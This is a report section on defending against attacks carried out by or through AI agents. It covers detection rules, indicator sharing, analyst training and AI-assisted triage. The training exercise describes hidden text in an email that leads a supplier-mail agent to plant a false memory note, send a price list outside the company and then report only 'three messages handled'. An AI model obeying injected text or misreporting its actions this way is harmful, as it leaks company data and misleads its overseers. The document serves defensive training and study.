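The company can block the address immediately, but the attackers use proxies and will soon have another. The local rule works whatever address they use and would trigger when they test the stolen key, before the bill grows. It needs a provider that reports where each call came from. Most false alarms will come from developers who have copied a key to their own machines, which the company will want to know about anyway.

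Some companies publish detection rules along with their findings. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* gives the cloud log record of an intrusion that used eight identities in four accounts over 16 days, together with indicators and two detection rules. In one burst, the attacker made 56 calls in 141 milliseconds. Amazon automatically turns MadPot's data into signatures for its own detection services, which is much faster than publishing rules but helps only its customers.

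A finding can change as it passes through these steps. Unit 42 wrote that it couldn't recover any operator input after the initial task. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* turned this into a claim that the operator "sent one instruction over Telegram and walked away". The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes data theft to the AI-driven attacks, although the theft was the part done manually.

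Repeated reports can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. Cybernews points out that the FBI's alert on ARTEX summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents. An analyst who counts the alert as a twelfth source, or treats the FBI's figure of 1,600 consoles as support for Censys, is counting the same evidence twice. Each record should therefore name the original observer.

Automated threat records can mislead security teams. SOCRadar's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* (2026) is a threat record made from what appears to be an Amazon how-to article about keeping customers' agents apart. It lists authorised developers signing in as the first step of an attack, and includes a file hash tagged with high confidence as espionage. A how-to article contains no malware, so the software probably mistook another string on the page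 for a hash. Such errors add to the false positives that security teams already deal with. *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by the intelligence company Flashpoint in which 65% of respondents named alert noise and false positives as a problem, and 55% named a lack of analyst time.

### What the records leave out

The STIX-style record above would be the same for an agent, a script or a person. The standard has objects for tools, malware and techniques, and lets users define extensions, but it has no standard fields for the details that are particular to an agent:

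| Missing field | What a defender could do with it | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Ask the right provider for help; notice when attackers change models | Provider's records, an open server, or traps like those of Pasquini and colleagues |
| Agent software | Expect the habits and mistakes of that software | The same sources, or a scan |
| Prompt patterns | Search the company's own traces for the same injected text or cover story | Provider's records, decoys, the victim's traces |
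| Tool sequence | Write a rule that survives a change of address | Decoys, the victim's logs |

Partial proposals exist for most of these. In 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI suggested adding techniques specific to language models to MITRE's catalogues. In 2025, the security researcher Thomas Roccia proposed "indicators of prompt compromise" and released NOVA, a free tool whose rules match prompts by keywords, by meaning or by a language model's judgement. The traps in *Say Shibboleth* could supply the names of the model and the agent software, and each entry should then record whether the name came from a log or was inferred from behaviour.

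Analysts would also need to use the fields with care. Trend Micro describes two groups whose agents worked in very similar ways and shared several tools. The groups still appear to be separate, mainly because one works in Spanish and the other in Portuguese. A matching tool sequence may therefore identify the software rather than the attacker.

### Who passes the warnings on

Unit 42 shared the Hermes findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies give each other intelligence that they can build into their products. It also told OpenAI, which had already disabled an account that it believes belonged to the same campaign. Several newer bodies are meant to do this for AI in particular:

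- MITRE started its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024. Companies submit accounts of attacks on AI systems, and the other participants receive them without identifying details.
- The US agency CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. It lists what a company can voluntarily tell the agency about an incident and explains how the agency may pass it on.
- The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Banks, hospitals and other industries have had centres of this kind for years.
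- The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large American AI developers, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

Participation in all of these is voluntary, and because much of the exchange is confidential, outsiders can't tell how many attacks it has stopped. The forum is well placed to combine what each provider sees of an attacker who uses several models. But the FBI found mostly Chinese models on attackers' ARTEX installations, and the developers of those models are not members. An AI-ISAC could reach the companies that run exposed gateways more easily than a group of developers can.

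### Whether to publish prompts and indicators

Critics complained in 2025 that Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 contained no indicators of compromise. The case for publishing indicators is strong when potential victims don't know they may have been attacked. Amazon could notify its own customers about the stolen keys, but many of the hundreds of targets must have been other companies' customers, and a stolen key works until its owner replaces it. Published evidence also lets outsiders check a company's claims, which matters when the company sells a defence against the threat it reports.

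Sharing prompts is riskier than sharing addresses, because an attacker's prompt may contain a victim's name, stolen personal data or a working password. Publishing the agents' target list would suggest that hundreds of organisations had been breached when many hadn't, and some of them might sue. A US law of 2015 protects companies that share threat indicators if they first remove irrelevant personal information, but Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025, and a lawyer may reasonably hesitate to approve sharing a 40-page agent memory.

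Attackers also read these reports. They can copy word for word a cover story that gets a model to cooperate, and ARTEX operators now know that a free model service may be a decoy. Pasquini and colleagues have published the code for their traps, so attackers can test agents against them in advance. But withholding details or code offers only limited protection, as the late withdrawal of ARTEX's code showed.

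Publishing can also waste defenders' time. After the official fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and the security community had to check each one, according to Help Net Security. Language models can produce false indicators just as easily.

The objections apply mainly to complete prompts and named targets, which a company can leave out. It can publish addresses, techniques and detection rules immediately, describe a cover story without giving the exact wording, and send each stolen key only to its owner and the provider that issued it. It can share full prompts with other providers and with researchers who agree to keep them private. Outsiders would still have to trust some claims, but the company could reduce this problem by letting an independent team read the full records, as OpenAI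 did after the Hugging Face intrusion.

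## 2025 to December 2026: training security teams and keeping their skills current

A published finding about stolen keys or planted secrets helps a company only if someone there can check its own logs for the same thing. Few analysts have ever read an agent's trace, and companies have to keep teaching this skill because entry-level analysts often stay less than a year (Glas, Kersten and colleagues, *T1GER*, 2026).

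### Five tasks to train for

It's hard to test whether somebody "understands AI security", but easy to test whether they can do a particular task. For attacks that involve agents, an analyst should be able to:

1. read a trace and find the entry where the harmful aim first appears;
2. tell a hijacked agent from a faulty one;
3. join the trace to identity and endpoint records, so that a tool call, a sign-in and a new process line up;
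4. write a detection rule and test it on harmless activity;
5. stop an agent without destroying the evidence.

The second task matters because the two cases need different responses. If an agent updates the wrong supplier because two names look alike, its developers have to fix the agent. If a stranger's email told the agent to make the change, the analyst has to search every other mailbox for the same email.

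The fifth task goes against habits analysts learned from malware, where wiping the machine is often the safe choice. Wiping an agent's machine can delete its memory store and any unsaved part of the trace. Asking the agent to explain itself is also unsafe, because the question adds entries to the conversation and may set off another tool call, and the answer is unreliable.

The main American list of security skills doesn't yet go into this much detail. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025), released that December, gave its AI Security area 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. It describes the area as understanding AI systems and using them securely, which is broader than detecting attacks. An employer can use the list to write a job description, but still has to turn it into tasks that somebody can pass or fail.

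### What each form of training practises

In a prompt-injection contest, players write text to try to get an agent to break its rules. They learn how little it can take, and they see at once whether an attempt worked. But because the attacks are their own, they always know when one is under way. DEF CON's *AI SecureOps* (2026), a two-day contest-style training that cost $2,000 in August, also covers monitoring and incident response.

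Courses cover more topics. SANS, a large security training organisation, offers *SEC546*, which has 19 labs and takes five days, or 30 hours at the student's own pace. One lab covers terminating an agent safely and another covers detecting poisoned context and altered tool responses. Most of the rest are about building defences such as gateways and sandboxes, so the course suits engineers at least as well as analysts. SANS's *Q1 2026 Product Catalog* (2026) also lists a three-day course on generative AI, including agents and MCP, with 11 labs. For beginners, *SEC411* has three labs and more than 14 hours of material, and SANS adds new content during a student's four months of access.

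Shorter workshops usually focus on one or two of the tasks. Sharad describes three sessions planned for .conf26, SIEM maker Splunk's 2026 conference. The first is a 90-minute workshop on turning an unfamiliar data source into a working detection. The second covers how agents behave, and in the third, participants build detections from an agent's tool calls, resource access and sequence of steps. The third session is close to what an analyst needs, though it ends with Splunk's own product catching the simulated attack. In Antisyphon Training's *Agentic AI Fundamentals for Cybersecurity Professionals*, participants spend four hours building a security agent and running it on real attack logs. They get a certificate of completion, which shows that they attended.

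In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an incident without touching any systems. CISA has run two on AI incidents, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. For the first, a four-hour exercise, CISA brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry. In *Thoughts*, josephtlucas praises the exercise but calls "information sharing" too broad a problem, and suggests asking what specific information each party lacks. A company could ask which of the model provider's records it would need after a hijacking, and whom it would phone to get them.

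A cyber range is a copy of a network where trainees investigate attacks with real tools. The range in *T1GER* uses the same SIEM interface as the commercial SOC that owns it, and contains about 300,000 security events and 150 million network logs recorded over two days. Trainees can learn to join records on a range like this, but they can't learn about agents unless it also includes agent traces.

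Only a purple-team exercise with a live agent tests a company's own logs and staff together. Palo Alto Networks said in *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025) that it would bring its attack agents into such exercises over time. It reported a simulated ransomware attack that took 25 minutes and called this a hundredfold increase in speed. The baseline appears to be the two days that real attackers typically took in 2024, so the figure compares a laboratory run with real intrusions. The company gave no results for the defenders, whom such exercises are meant to train.

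This is roughly how the forms compare on the five tasks:

| Form | Read a trace | Hijack or fault | Join records | Write and test a rule | Stop and preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection contest | Sometimes | No | No | No | No |
| Course with labs | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Tabletop exercise | No | In discussion | No | No | In discussion |
| Cyber range | If it has traces | If it includes faults | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
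| Purple-team exercise with a live agent | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second column is the weakest. Trainers like to show attacks, so trainees rarely see an agent that has made a mistake on its own, and they may assume that any odd action means the agent has been hijacked.

### A two-hour exercise with an injected email

A company can cover all five tasks in an afternoon with a copy of one of its own agents. Suppose the garden-tool company copies its supplier-mail agent to a test environment. The suppliers there are invented, the mail tool delivers only to a test server, and none of the credentials work anywhere else.

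The trainer sends the agent three emails, lets it run once and saves the logs. Everyone works from these logs, since a second run might turn out differently. The trainer mixes the relevant lines, shown below, with about 300 from ordinary staff accounts.

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00:02 | Operating system | Scheduled job starts the agent |
| 07:00:04 | Identity provider | Agent's account signs in to mail, files and finance |
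| 07:00:09 | Trace | Reads email 1: Hart Tools has a new phone number |
| 07:00:15 | Finance system | New phone number for Hart Toolworks |
| 07:00:22 | Trace | Reads email 2: Brook Steel has a new bank account |
| 07:00:29 | Finance system | New account number for Brook Steel; approval by the accounts manager, previous afternoon |
| 07:00:36 | Trace | Reads email 3: a question about delivery dates, followed by hidden text |
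| 07:00:44 | File server | Agent's account opens the purchase price list |
| 07:00:50 | Memory store | New note: the sender of email 3 is an approved auditor |
| 07:00:57 | Mail server | Agent's account sends the price list to an outside address |
| 07:01:05 | Trace | Summary: "three messages handled" |

The first ten minutes are a briefing on what the agent is for and what it may do. Participants then have 45 minutes to answer these questions on their own:

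| Question | Expected finding |
|---|---|
| What left the company, and when? | The price list, at 07:00:57 |
| What caused this? | The hidden text in email 3; the agent's instructions and the other emails don't mention a price list |
| Is the Hart Toolworks change part of the attack? | No. The agent confused two similar names, so somebody should correct the number and tell the developers |
| Is the Brook Steel change part of the attack? | No. The accounts manager approved it before the run |
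| What could still do harm? | The note in memory, and any copies of email 3 in other mailboxes |
| What would the logs show without the trace? | That the agent's account opened the price list and sent it out, but not why |

For the next 20 minutes, the participants work on a live copy of the agent, which the trainer starts with the false note still in its memory. They should disable the agent's account and keys, pause the scheduled job and freeze the process. They should then copy the trace, the memory store and email 3 before deleting the note. If the agent software saves its trace through the agent's account, disabling that account may lose the last entries, so the participants should first find out where the software writes the trace.

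They spend another 25 minutes on a rule and test it on 200 saved runs in which nothing bad happened. Somebody will probably propose an alert whenever the agent sends a file outside the company. If the agent sent order forms to suppliers in 24 of those runs, the rule would raise 24 false alarms (12%). Limiting it to addresses missing from the supplier records might reduce that to one. Testing on 200 runs can expose a bad rule but can't prove that a rule is good, because the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.5% even if the test produced no false alarms.

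The last 20 minutes are for discussing the answers and three scores:

- Time to detection runs from the moment the participants get the logs until they name the outgoing message and cite two records that support the finding.
- Missed steps are those absent from a list of eight: finding the message, tracing it to email 3, finding the note, searching other mailboxes, disabling the account, saving the trace, saving the memory store and telling the agent's owner.
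- False alarms are harmless or faulty events that the participant reported as attacks. The trainer counts the rule's false alarms separately.

Suppose one participant finds the theft in 12 minutes, misses three steps and reports all three emails as attacks. Another needs 25 minutes, misses one step and raises no false alarms. Adding up their scores would hide the difference between them. The first needs practice in checking approvals, and may have found the theft quickly by treating everything as suspicious. The second mainly needs to get faster at searching.

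### Keeping a rule current

An exercise like this and the rules people write in it go out of date. A team can keep both current by repeating the steps for each important new report. The ConnectWise case, in which attackers planted secrets in customers' tenants, is a good example.

1. **Report.** The team writes down the one behaviour it wants to detect: somebody adds a secret to an application that already exists. It also notes who observed this first.
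2. **Hypothesis.** "If this happened here, our cloud audit log would show it, and the SIEM would have the entry within 15 minutes."
3. **Safe re-enactment.** In a separate test tenant, the team gives a test agent an application identity and tells it to add a secret that lasts until 2028. The test application has no access to real data. The team repeats this several times, because the agent may use a different method each time. It also tries it on a local copy of an outside vendor's application, since ConnectWise's customers had one of those and a rule written for the company's own applications might miss it.
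4. **Log check.** Suppose the entries arrive after nine minutes with the application, the account and the time, but the SIEM has dropped the secret's expiry date. The hypothesis holds, but a rule that looks for unusually long-lived secrets would never fire until somebody fixed the import.
5. **Rule.** The SIEM raises an alert for any new secret on an existing application unless a planned renewal matches it.
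6. **False-alarm test.** The team runs the rule on the past 90 days. With 60 applications that each renew once a year, it should find about 15 new secrets. If 13 match a planned renewal, the other two are alerts. An analyst has to check both before calling them false, because one of them could be a real attack that nobody noticed.
7. **Date for review or removal.** Two alerts a quarter cost almost nothing, so the team keeps the rule, names an owner and sets a review in six months. It deletes the test secrets and adds the logs from step 3 to its training material.

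The team should also review a rule early when something it depends on changes. A changed log format is the most dangerous case. If the cloud provider renames a field, the rule stops matching and sends no alerts, just as it would in a month without attacks. The team could catch this by adding a harmless test secret every month and checking that the alert arrives.

A new model hardly affects the rule about secrets, because the log entry stays the same whoever adds the secret. It affects a baseline of an agent's usual behaviour much more, as well as the exercise above, where a new model might ignore the hidden text. A new tool gives an agent new ways to act, so the team should repeat steps 3 and 4 with it. An early review also makes sense after an attack that the rule missed, a new vendor application with broad permissions, or a sudden rise in alerts.

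Removing detection rules is harder than adding them because nobody wants to delete one that would have caught an attack. But every rule that produces false alarms takes time analysts could spend on alerts from other rules. A team should remove a rule if the company stops using the system it covers or if a broader rule catches everything it catches.

### Evidence that training improves detection

Some evidence suggests that exercises help people learn, but very little covers whether those people detect more attacks afterwards. *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that simulation has positive effects in higher education generally and that instructional support is an important factor. It also cites work on immersive training, according to which impressive technology doesn't by itself improve learning.

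The most careful study of security operations centre (SOC) training is *T1GER*. Glas and colleagues gave 144 students at two universities a lecture and, a week later, up to 90 minutes to investigate an attack in a real SOC's cyber range. They randomly assigned the students to one of two versions of the exercise. In the original, students could ask an experienced analyst for help. The new version gave feedback after each task, offered hints for a one-point deduction, and had a leaderboard.

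| Result | Original version (67) | New version (77) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished in time | 69% | 86% |
| Average time of those who finished | 73 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Knowledge of the SOC's procedure | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge of the SIEM | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Knowledge of this attack | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Knowledge that applies to other alerts | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The knowledge scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing would earn about 0.25. The new version clearly saved time, probably more than the difference in average times, because the averages leave out people who didn't finish, and more people didn't finish the original version. The new version also didn't need an experienced analyst to answer questions about the investigation.

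The paper slightly overstates its results by calling the knowledge outcomes equivalent. The differences weren't statistically significant, but the study had fewer than the planned 198 participants, and the largest gap was in knowledge that transfers to other alerts, which analysts need for attacks nobody has seen before. Both groups received training, so the trial can't show how much either version helped compared with no training.

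Higgins, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *EduSOC*, tested a 90-minute simulation in which students sort real incidents from false alarms. Language models play colleagues from other teams, such as the network team, and can point students to evidence but are told not to reveal the answer. The researchers compared 50 students before and after the session. The students became more confident in their abilities, but gains in knowledge varied between classes, and greater confidence isn't necessarily good without greater knowledge. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement could come from students seeing the same ten questions twice.

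*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) summarises a randomised field experiment by Lee and colleagues with employees outside the SOC. Employees who played a phishing game during their normal work over several weeks became better at detecting and avoiding phishing than a control group. This is the best evidence here that training changes what people do at work, but judging one's own email is much simpler than investigating an intrusion.

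None of these studies tested attacks on or by AI agents. No controlled study appears to have shown that training makes SOC analysts better at detecting such attacks, and the courses and workshops described above have no published results of that kind.

*SAIBERSOC* (2020) injects known attacks into a SOC's data and records which ones the analysts report. In its experiment with students, those who used one tool configuration had about three times the odds of finding one of the attacks compared with those who used another (p = 0.03), and they also filed more false reports. The experiment compared tool settings, but the same method could compare analysts before and after a course.

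A study would need about 40 analysts in each group to show reliably that training raises detection of one attack from 50% to 80%, but the SOC in *T1GER* employs only 10 to 15 people. To get enough data, several companies could pool their results, or a study could test each analyst on several different attacks. A single company can still use its own scores to decide what to practise next, but those scores don't prove that a course works.

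### When AI does the triage

Companies that sell automated defences argue that better-trained people won't be enough. Google said in its November report on ARTEX and similar frameworks that their speed and scale introduce "a new defensive challenge", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Palo Alto Networks writes that attacks now outpace traditional methods of detection and response, and that defenders need products that also use AI. Taken to its conclusion, this argument means that people are too slow to defend against such attacks.

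That is true of the first response to the fastest attacks. But Palo Alto Networks writes in the same post that AI mostly amplifies familiar techniques and that the foundations of detection still hold. Speed matters less when deciding whether an ambiguous email is harmless than when stopping an application that has just given itself administrator rights. With the email, the main danger is a wrong answer that nobody checks.

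AI makes much of this work faster. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports a trial in which 149 novices worked about 26% faster with Microsoft's assistant and were 7% more accurate. It notes that Microsoft was evaluating its own product and that nobody has independently replicated the result. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a range of 22 to 26% from a randomised trial, but this may well be the same research, so the two shouldn't count as separate confirmation. In the same trial, experts were about 26% slower on a response task.

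*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the most useful numbers on what happens when the AI is wrong. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, a second unknowingly received the emails in the agent's order, and a control group worked without the agent.

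With the agent's help, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that they skip every email the agent clears and that the agent makes no mistakes. It happened to make none on the 93 real emails in the sample. With 80% accuracy and more malicious mail, the gain was about threefold. Most of the gain came from skipping cleared emails, and much less from reading the agent's explanations.

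Bono planted mistakes in the agent's verdicts to see how analysts handled them. Analysts who saw the agent wrongly clear a malicious email missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. They also raised fewer false alarms, wrongly flagging 14% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, compared with 35% in the control group. In a queue with 19 harmless emails and one planted mistake, that means about four fewer false alarms and 0.29 more missed attacks, or roughly 14 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. The trade is worthwhile if a missed email does less harm than 14 false alarms, but a phishing email that lets an intruder into the company does far more.

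Having analysts recheck the emails an agent has cleared does help if the company hides the agent's verdict. The control group, which couldn't see the verdict, caught 83% of the planted mistakes. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the cleared emails because they will mostly agree with the agent, but that doesn't follow when the verdict is hidden.

Summaries raise a similar problem. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that a person and a model wrote together did better. An analyst who reads only the automatic summary cannot tell what it left out.

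Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations. Almost all rated over-reliance as the highest of five risks, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. One manager described how people use a model, find that it works, skip a review because it's easier, and then skip it again. An analyst expected skills to erode and compared this to people no longer being able to read a paper map.

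The interviews can't show how often these fears come true, and no study appears to have measured whether SOC analysts lose skill when AI does their triage. Thurner and colleagues' participants also thought that models help inexperienced staff most, but some said that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes. Many juniors have become experts by doing triage, so a company that automates all of it may later have nobody who can supervise the AI.

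Addington expects that analysts will still hunt for threats, imitate attackers, write detections, oversee AI and make judgement calls when a model is confident but the business context is unclear. All of these tasks require knowing what an ordinary alert looks like. The company could therefore leave a share of the alerts to people and hide the agent's verdict until they have decided. This would give junior analysts practice and provide a check on the agent.

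If analysts re-examine 5% of the alerts the agent closes, and the agent wrongly closes one real attack a month, an attack will turn up in their sample about once every 20 months. The company would learn more quickly by planting known attacks, as *SAIBERSOC* does, and counting how many the agent closes and how many of those the analysts catch. Twice a year, it could also have analysts repeat the two-hour exercise with new emails and no AI assistant. If they take longer each time or miss more steps, they are probably losing skills they will need when the agent is wrong or unavailable.
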